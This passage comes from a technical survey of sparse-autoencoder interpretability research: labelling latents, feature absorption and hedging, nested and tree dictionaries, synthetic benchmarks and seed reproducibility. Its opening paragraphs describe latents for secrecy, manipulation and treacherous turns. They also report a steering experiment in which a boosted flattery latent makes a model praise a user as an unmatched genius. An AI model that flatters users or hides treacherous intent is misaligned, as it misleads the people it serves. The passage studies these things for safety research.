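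The researchers looked in particular for latents connected with ways a model could cause harm, and found ones for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. Forcing several of these on changed the model's output. With the flattery latent set to five times its maximum activation, the model told a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" that he was an unmatched genius. Without the intervention, it replied that the saying was old and well known.

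Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such latents. A model can represent lying without being inclined to lie, and its training text contains many traitors, flatterers and killer robots, so it would be surprising if it did not represent them. When the researchers asked the model about itself, the active latents included one for ghosts and one for artificial intelligence that escapes human control. The model might use the latent for escaped AI to explain that it is trained to be harmless. The researchers have not shown that any of these latents are useful for safety.

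They picked most of the catalogue by hand, so it shows that such latents exist but not how common they are. For a fairer sample, they compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly easier to interpret on average. Most latents were also not simply copies of neurons, since 82% of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

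### Having a model write the labels

People can't inspect millions of latents, so researchers have other language models write the labels and test them. Cunningham and colleagues reported scores from a method that a group at OpenAI had introduced for neurons. In this method, a model predicts a latent's activations from its label alone, and the simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to make a prediction for every token.

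Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper public version. They ran Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where the latents were active. For each latent, a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked and wrote a label. Two of their tests then ask a model to use the label to sort examples:

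- In detection, the model sees passages without marks and decides which of them activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. For a label about positions in American football, marks on "tight end" would fit and marks on "about" would not.

Each latent had 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its range of values, and 100 others. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5. The median scores were:

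| What the labels describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, the 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 most active neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| An untrained SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
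| Labels assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Latents scored clearly higher than neurons in both models, but at a score of 0.76, about one answer in four was still wrong. Better label writers might not help much, since a person's labels for 100 latents scored 0.75 and 0.74, almost the same as Llama's. The random baseline is low here, although other researchers have found that SAEs trained on random transformers can score well.

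Labelling a million latents would cost an estimated $200, and testing the labels by fuzzing would cost about $6,800 at the researchers' prices. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline on 540 latents in Llama 3.2 1B, at a cost of $5 for the labels and $45 for the scores.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A latent's label depends on which examples are used to write it. One Gemma latent had top examples about buffers, so the model labeled it as responding to things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activation values also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, which showed that the latent responds partly to spelling. A label that covered those too raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers would probably have missed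 the role of spelling if they had also tested the first label only on top examples.

A wider selection can also obscure the pattern. For another latent, the model used the top examples to write a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. From the wider selection, it wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. But on average, examples from the whole range gave slightly better labels, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 compared with 0.73 for the top examples.

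Fuzzing and detection catch different faults. One latent's label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The label described the right kind of word, so the marked tokens looked correct, but such verbs also occur in many passages where the latent is inactive. Neither test is good at catching a label that is slightly too broad. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage where the latent is inactive is usually about something else. A label that mentions banks would pass even if the latent responds only to banks in financial news, because few of the random passages would mention a bank. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which many labels could not be used to tell apart latents with similar directions.

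Random passages also reveal little about sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent is active when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure, partly because it requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, without using labels. Many latents that looked interpretable often failed to activate on the new texts, even though human raters confirmed that these texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven kinds of SAE tested, but the larger Gemma dictionary had better label scores in the study by Paulo and colleagues. A larger dictionary may therefore have latents that are easier to describe but more likely to miss cases that fit the description.

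Some latents have no simple label based on the text that activates them, because their consistent pattern is in how they affect the output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma that makes words connected with reputation more likely, although the texts that activate it have no obvious common subject. They labelled such latents by intervening on them and seeing which next tokens became more likely. To test a label, they had another model read text generated with and without the intervention, and measured how much more probable the label was after the text with the intervention. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average, so a low fuzzing score doesn't always mean that a latent is meaningless.

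### Scores that don't depend on the label

A high score is evidence for a label only if the test can't be passed without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. The site cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the point where the latent is strongest, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. In the other passages, the marks fall elsewhere. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the labels.

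The website had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in the non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not a clear lead. A rule that uses only the number of marks doesn't depend on where they were placed, and it scored 0.969.

The models rarely followed the shortcut when the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases per model. Labels assigned at random also scored close to 0.5 in the study by Paulo and colleagues, which would be unlikely if their scoring model had mostly ignored the labels. Chen also ran a simulation test on passages cut at random points, so that position gave no clue. Across 49 latents, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.331 when it read the right labels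 and 0.013 when it read shuffled ones. The labels carry information, but less than the stored scores suggest.

### Which concepts get a latent

A set of good labels can still leave out much of what a model represents. To measure coverage, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether any label specifically identified the concept. The model could list every London borough when asked, but even the dictionary with 34 million latents had one for only about 60% of them.

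Whether a concept has a latent depends strongly on how often it occurs in the data. The researchers checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent was slightly below

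1 / (number of live latents)

For the largest dictionary, this threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The researchers couldn't tell whether the threshold applies to a concept's frequency in the language model's training data or in the SAE's, because the two datasets were very similar.

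A dictionary may have no latent for a rare but dangerous subject, which is a problem for anyone using it as an inventory of the model's concepts. A combination of latents can still carry the information. For example, Templeton and colleagues suggest that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York State could together specify New York City.

### From a label to the model's answer

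A single concept can have several latents. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in the largest dictionary respond to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Another dictionary may divide the same concept differently. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

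The most active latents are also not necessarily the ones that affect the answer. Templeton and colleagues had the model complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active latent to zero in turn. Removing the latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" the most. Ranked by activation, the Lakers latent was only 70th and the California latent 97th, and three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the same method found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts. Examples of what activates a latent can show that it tracks a recognisable concept, but finding out whether the model uses it for a particular answer requires an intervention.

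## Why latents split and absorb one another

In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger dictionary trained on the same activations. For example, the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one San Francisco latent, and the largest has eleven. If latents simply matched the model's own features, a larger dictionary would add the features the smaller one missed and leave the others unchanged.

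Suppose a model represents every punctuation mark with a unit vector p, and adds a weaker vector of length 0.5, at right angles to p, which is u for commas and v for full stops. A dictionary with a single latent along p cannot reconstruct the weaker vectors. Two latents along p + u and p + v reconstruct both marks exactly, with one active latent at a time. Three latents along p, u and v also reconstruct both marks exactly, but each mark needs two active latents, with a summed activation of 1.5 instead of √1.25, or about 1.12. So even a dictionary with room for all three has a lower loss without a latent for punctuation in general. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the general category may be the one that matters for the model's behaviour.

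This split reflects a real difference in the model's activations, since the encoder could not separate commas from full stops otherwise. But those activations can be described equally accurately as "comma or full stop" or as "punctuation, plus the kind of mark". The sparsity term determines which description the autoencoder learns, regardless of which one the rest of the model uses.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with classifiers limited to k latents. They counted a split when allowing one more latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases detected.) In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l. Splits were more common in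 dictionaries with a lower L0. The researchers don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and either level of detail can be useful.

### How a general latent acquires exceptions

In a more troublesome case, a general latent survives but fails to activate on some of its examples. Suppose "starts with S" and the word "short" are represented by orthogonal unit vectors p and c, so the activation on "short" is p + c. Two separate latents reconstruct it perfectly with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent along p + c also reconstructs it perfectly, with a value of only √2, about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, using one latent instead of two frees one of the k places for another latent.

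For this to work, the general latent has to stay off when the word is "short". An encoder can arrange that with these weights:

general latent: encoder p − c, decoder p

"short" latent: encoder √2 c, decoder (p + c)/√2

The activation for another word that starts with S, such as "sun", contains p but not c, so the general latent has value 1 and the "short" latent has value 0. For "short", the general latent has value (p − c)·(p + c) = 0 and the "short" latent has value √2. The autoencoder reconstructs both activations exactly. This is feature absorption, which leaves the general latent's decoder direction correct but adds an exception for "short" to its encoder. The "short" latent's encoder detects only c, but its decoder writes both p and c.

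*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general case. If the two features have strengths z₁ and z₂, the sparsity penalty is z₁ + z₂ for separate latents and √(z₁² + z₂²) for a merged one, which is always less when both strengths are positive. Partial absorption also lowers the penalty. If the general latent keeps half its value on "short", the penalty is 0.5 + √1.25, or about 1.62. The penalty falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption.

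The saving depends on a hierarchy in which c never occurs without p. "Short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can safely add p. If c also occurred without p, the merged latent would add p where it didn't belong. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the researchers made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on exactly those inputs, a fifth of those where it should have fired. The two features outside the hierarchy were unaffected.

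### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in trained language models, the same researchers chose a property that a model knows and anyone can label: the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and left the last one for the model to complete. They recorded activations at the word to be spelled and trained a probe for each of the 26 letters, keeping 20% of the words for testing. They mostly used Gemma 2 2B and its public Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, but also trained their own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

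For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. There was usually one clear candidate, or at most a few, but no SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. One latent in layer 3, with an F1 of 0.81, appeared to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead.

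The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on this word it was about five times as active as the main latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. To test whether the model used that contribution, the researchers set latents to zero and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they took the probe's direction out of this latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The model had therefore used the part of the latent that pointed along the probe to identify the first letter of "short".

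To count such cases automatically, they collected words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's own latents. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer was at least slightly aligned with the probe and had a clearly larger effect than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers.

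The absorption rate probably understates the problem, since it leaves out words on which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakly active. It also can't be measured after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the position where the model answers. Spelling may, however, be unusually prone to absorption, because each common word can have its own latent and always starts with the same letter. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues worry about latents for bias or deception, where an unnoticed failure to activate would matter much more, but they tested only spelling. Absorption could also explain some of the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured on a wider range of latents. Like absorption, this problem got worse as dictionaries grew.

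### Too few latents

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than features. In their simplest case, the SAE has one latent for two features, f₁ and f₂. Feature f₁ is active alone on 20% of inputs and with f₂ on another 5%, and f₂ is never active alone. Ideally, the latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

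Training does something else, and the calculation is short. Let the latent point along (cos θ) f₁ + (sin θ) f₂, where the features are unit vectors at right angles. Its mean squared error is

0.3 − 0.2 cos²θ − 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

At θ = 0, where the latent points exactly along f₁, the error is 0.05. The error falls to its minimum of 0.038 where tan 2θ = 0.5, at an angle of about 13 degrees. The best latent therefore contains 0.24 times as much of f₂ as of f₁, close to the ratio of about a quarter in the trained SAE. The researchers call this hedging, because the latent reconstructs two features imperfectly instead of one perfectly. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in this case, because mixing in f₂ never makes the latent active on more inputs.

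Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy, only a correlation. When f₂ was less likely in the presence of f₁, the latent acquired a negative component of f₂. When the two were positively correlated but f₂ could also occur alone, a strong enough penalty did remove the mixing. Two independent features produced no mixing in the latent, although the decoder's constant vector picked up some of f₂. With a latent for each feature, the SAE handled the correlated pairs correctly, but a hierarchical pair then leads to absorption. The two faults differ in most other respects too:

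| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The sparsity constraint | The reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few for all the features |
| Effect | An exception in the encoder, an addition to another latent's decoder | The same mixture in encoder and decoder |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Requires | A hierarchy | Any correlation |

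The researchers looked for hedging in language models by training an SAE, adding 64 new latents and continuing training. If an old latent's decoder direction had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected for random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the measure was far higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger ones. It fell as dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested. In a separate run they added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most to it responds to "rel", an attribute that web pages use for these and other links.

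Dictionaries for large models probably show both some hedging and absorption. Hedging occurs when a dictionary lacks latents for some features, and even the largest dictionaries seem to miss some. For example, some London boroughs have no latent in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Absorption can occur because these dictionaries are large enough to have separate latents for many general features and their special cases.

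### The wrong number of active latents

Latents can mix features even when each feature has its own latent, if too few latents may be active at once. Suppose a TopK SAE has two latents for two features at right angles, each of which is present alone on 10% of inputs, while both are present on 2%. With k = 2, the true directions give no error. With k = 1, they miss one feature whenever both are present, so the average error is 0.02. If each latent tilts 5.7 degrees towards the other, the error on inputs with one feature rises from 0 to about 0.01, but the error on inputs with both falls from 1 to 0.8. The average error drops to 0.018, so training favors the slightly wrong directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) claims more generally that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features.

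How well the latents detected first letters also depended on L0. At low L0 they were precise but missed many words. Raising L0 let them catch more words, but they were then often active on the wrong ones. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues warn against treating these as the right values, since the best L0 varied by letter. Lowering L0 below the number of features actually active may also make the latents' directions worse, which is a problem for the usual comparison of designs because it counts the same reconstruction at a lower L0 as an improvement.

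### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, one inside the other like Russian dolls. Training works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a series of sizes, such as 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. A variant draws the sizes at random for each batch.
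2. The encoder computes the values of all the latents, as in any SAE.
3. The decoder makes one reconstruction from the first 128 latents alone, another from the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary.
4. Training minimises the sum of the errors of all the reconstructions.

In the BatchTopK version, the loss (apart from the usual auxiliary term for dead latents) is

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The smallest dictionary has to do the best it can with few latents, so its latents tend to represent common, general features. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and the one for "short" is only in a larger one. On "short", the small dictionary's squared error is 1 if the general latent is active and 2 if it is silent. Absorption still saves an active latent in the full dictionary, but it now raises the error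 of the small one.

Martin-Linares and Ling report that Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had much less splitting and absorption than other designs on SAEBench, a set of SAE tests described in a later section. They also describe the SAEs' reconstruction as competitive, but Jin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were the only design in the comparison that made the language model's predictions measurably worse. Training them also takes more compute because of the extra reconstructions.

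Matryoshka SAEs have a less obvious drawback, because their inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs and therefore hedge. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues noticed that absorption subtracts some of the special case from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds some. They therefore weighted each dictionary's reconstruction error separately to balance the two effects. In a toy model with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the effects nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest of five had about a third of the full dictionary's weight. This improved on both standard and Matryoshka SAEs in several tests, including one for splitting, though another test favoured larger weights for reasons they couldn't explain. One set of weights can't balance every feature, because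 the right balance depends on how often each feature occurs and which others it occurs with.

Martin-Linares and Ling instead trained Matryoshka SAEs in seven rounds, each time carrying over the latents that contributed most to the model's next-token loss, and ended with 197. They copied and froze the selected latents' encoder directions between rounds, so later rounds didn't discover these latents independently, but the latents stayed useful as the rest of the SAE changed.

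### Two remedies from 2026

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It arranges the latents in levels, and each latent below the top level may have a parent. A latent with a parent can be active only when its parent is. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", absorption between the two is impossible, because silencing the parent would also silence the child. As in a Matryoshka SAE, training also reconstructs the activation from the first level alone, from the first two, and so on. Poor assignments leave many children dead, so the algorithm periodically moves dead latents to parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly.

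The same study shows why co-occurrence isn't enough to identify a hierarchy. A latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those unrelated words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' decoder directions to align with a probe for the child's concept. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs produced more pairs that passed both tests than the other designs did. They were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and their reconstructions were better. Their main drawback is a large number of dead latents. A tree also gives each latent only one parent, so it can't represent some overlapping hierarchies, such as those containing "short", which is both a word with S and an adjective.

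Jin and colleagues kept the architecture unchanged and added a penalty computed over many inputs together. Take 100 words starting with S, of which four are "short". For each latent, the penalty squares its values on all the words, adds them up and takes the square root. With separate latents this gives √100 for the general one and √4 for "short", or 12 in total. With absorption it gives √96 + √8, about 12.6. Absorption therefore has a higher penalty across the batch, even though it has a lower one when each word is penalized separately. The comparison across the batch would reverse if "short" made up more than half the words. Jin and colleagues checked the corresponding condition from their proof on 4,555 pairs affected by absorption, and it held for 88.1% of them.

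Such a penalty would push unrelated features together if it were applied to every pair of latents. The researchers therefore compare each latent only with its nearest neighbour, and multiply the penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder directions. In the example, this factor is 0 for the separate directions p and c but 0.5 for p and the merged direction. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, the penalty reduced splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even lower rates of both, but worse reconstruction. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty could also suppress latents for distinct features that happen to have similar directions.

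### A test with 16,384 known features

The toy models above have only a handful of features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger one, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has a fixed direction, and an activation is a sum of the directions of the active features, of which there are 34 on average. Individual features are active on between 0.05% and 40% of samples. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees with up to three generations of descendants. A child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Further correlations link features at random.

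In the standard test, researchers train SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. They deliberately make the dictionary too small, as dictionaries for language models presumably are. Because they know when each feature is active, they can score each latent directly as a detector of the feature it matches best.

Matryoshka SAEs had the highest average F1, about 0.88, and their directions matched the true features best, but their explained variance was poor. Probes trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information a linear classifier needed. As in the first-letter experiment, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Stronger correlations between features improved the reconstructions but slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging.

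*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time. They pick the latent closest to the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what is left. This design gave the best reconstructions but had some of the worst latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, the reconstructions improved, but the latents matched the true features less closely. The search had found combinations of latents that fitted the accidental overlaps between features. This is another reason to use the simple encoder, besides those that Bricken and colleagues gave.

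### Features that are not single directions

Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a single direction, but some features of language models may not be. Both *SynthSAEBench* and *Feature Hedging* cite work by Joshua Engels and others on this point. The standard example is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, with Monday next to both Tuesday and Sunday. The feature occupies a plane, and each day corresponds to an angle.

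When a model places the days of the week in a circle, no single SAE latent can represent a day's angle on that circle. Two coordinates that can be positive or negative would locate any day, but latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to cover the plane, and most days would then need two active latents. With seven latents, one for each day, only one has to be active at a time, so the sparsity constraint favours this arrangement. Each latent would be easy to label, but the labels wouldn't show that the days form a circle. A researcher would have to compare the latents' directions to find out.

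A quantity that varies smoothly around a circle has no natural number of latents. With 7 evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the largest squared error is 19% of the activation's squared length. It falls to 5% with 14 latents and 1.3% with 28. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a growing dictionary can keep splitting the same feature, and none of the pieces corresponds to a unit in the model. A later section describes a curved representation like this that a model uses to track line length.

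The general category can be harder to represent than its parts. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this to prove that a finite group of such latents, all of which must be active, can pick out a set of activations only if no other activations lie between members of the set. One boundary is enough to separate Wednesday from the other days on the circle. But if activations unrelated to days lie at the centre, no such group can include all seven days and exclude those activations. The model may also have a separate direction for days in general, which would move the whole circle away from the unrelated activations and make the category separable.

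### From synthetic data to language models

SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in language models. Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstructions, Matching Pursuit SAEs have the opposite, probes outperform both, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform nearly equally. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction because the patterns were known before the benchmark existed.

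The choice of synthetic data can change which SAE design looks best, as tests of Matching Pursuit show. According to Cao and colleagues, the original study found that Matching Pursuit recovered a small artificial hierarchy faithfully, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct the data. But in their own tests on GPT-2 small, Matching Pursuit had significantly more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. Unlike the larger toy model, which has crowded dimensions, the small one favoured the wrong design for GPT-2 small.

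Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from the imperfect scores that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that SAEs fail even when the assumption is true, but not that it is true of language models, where curved features could add further errors. The scores also can't be applied directly to real models, because nobody knows how many features those models have, how strongly the features correlate, or how deep their hierarchies go. The researchers estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but the figure of a billion is a guess. They recommend using the benchmark to test designs quickly and find out why they fail, with language models as the final test.

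## Repeat runs, random baselines and benchmarks

To check whether a dictionary's good scores mean anything, researchers can train it again and see whether the same latents reappear. They can also run the usual tests on a dictionary that ought to fail them.

### The same training with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

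Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them up using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents met both conditions. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

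A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so the standard isn't extreme, but two random directions wouldn't meet it. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activations, their cosine is typically within about 0.04 of zero.

The share of a dictionary's latents with no match in any dictionary trained from another seed fell only slowly as seeds were added. With nine seeds, it was still about 35%. A curve that levels off above zero fit the decline much better than one that falls to zero.

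The unmatched latents had lower label scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on the detection test. It was paired with a latent in the other SAE that responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would not have found a latent closely matching the first.

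The 30% figure depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active per token, and it rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier researchers had found over 90% of latents shared in smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. Still, the trend with size counts against the hope that larger dictionaries would converge on one set of latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

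### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE when added, so they carried information it had missed. Others could replace latents in the smaller SAE that behaved similarly.

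To test whether latents can be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE writes each direction d as a sparse sum of more basic ones:

d ≈ m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + …

The latents of an SAE often decomposed into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, as absorption would predict. For example, the merged latent for "short" in the previous section had the decoder direction (p + c)/√2, which a meta-SAE could split into "starts with S" and the rest of the word.

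A decomposition doesn't show which level of description the model uses, though. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for canonical units with other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

### Scores settle before the latents do

The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared them with references trained on 500 million. They applied the same matching standard as Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a match in the reference was:

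| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The usual test scores barely reflected this. At 5 million activations, the reconstructions were only modestly worse than the reference's, and probes on single latents were about as accurate. Label scores sometimes went down with more data. Two SAEs can therefore have similar scores but almost no closely matching latents.

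The true overlap between independent runs may be even lower, because these runs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that the researchers print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a study that matched latents across the layers of Gemma 2, because every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

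Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it approach the same latents as the dataset grows, if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. More data alone can't guarantee either condition.

Gerasimov and others gave a more reassuring account of the mismatches in June 2026. They found that the latents that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and clustered in small subspaces that recurred across seeds. For example, three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can together represent any point in a plane, and so can three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No latent in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the other, so none counts as shared, although both sets describe the same plane.

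### When two latents count as the same

All these percentages compare the latents' directions, which is only one way to compare them. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three kinds of similarity:

- Decoder similarity compares the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction.
- Activation similarity compares how strongly they are active on the same inputs.
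- Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is taken away.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can provably disagree completely, even with perfect reconstruction. For example, latents for capital L and lower-case l could both write the same "starts with L" direction but never be active on the same token. Two latents that are always active together could also write directions at right angles. If the output depends linearly on the activation, causal similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output, so latents that are never active together have no causal similarity, however similar their directions are.

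The researchers also replace the yes-or-no match with a graded one. They give each latent a weight, its mean squared activation as a share of the dictionary's total, and look for the way to move all the weight from one dictionary to the other with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is smaller for moves between latents with similar activations, and a latent's weight can be split among several latents in the other dictionary. Two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories each had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my". Of the first latent's weight, 98.75% went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight, so the second latent covered nearly everything the first did and a good deal more.

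In the larger dictionaries they tested, for GPT-2 small and two other models, the weakest latents together held about 10% of the weight but accounted for 28 to 40% of the difference between seeds. This is partly reassuring, because the latents with the most weight are the most repeatable. But a latent for a rare subject also has little weight, and a safety researcher may be looking for exactly that latent.

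### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

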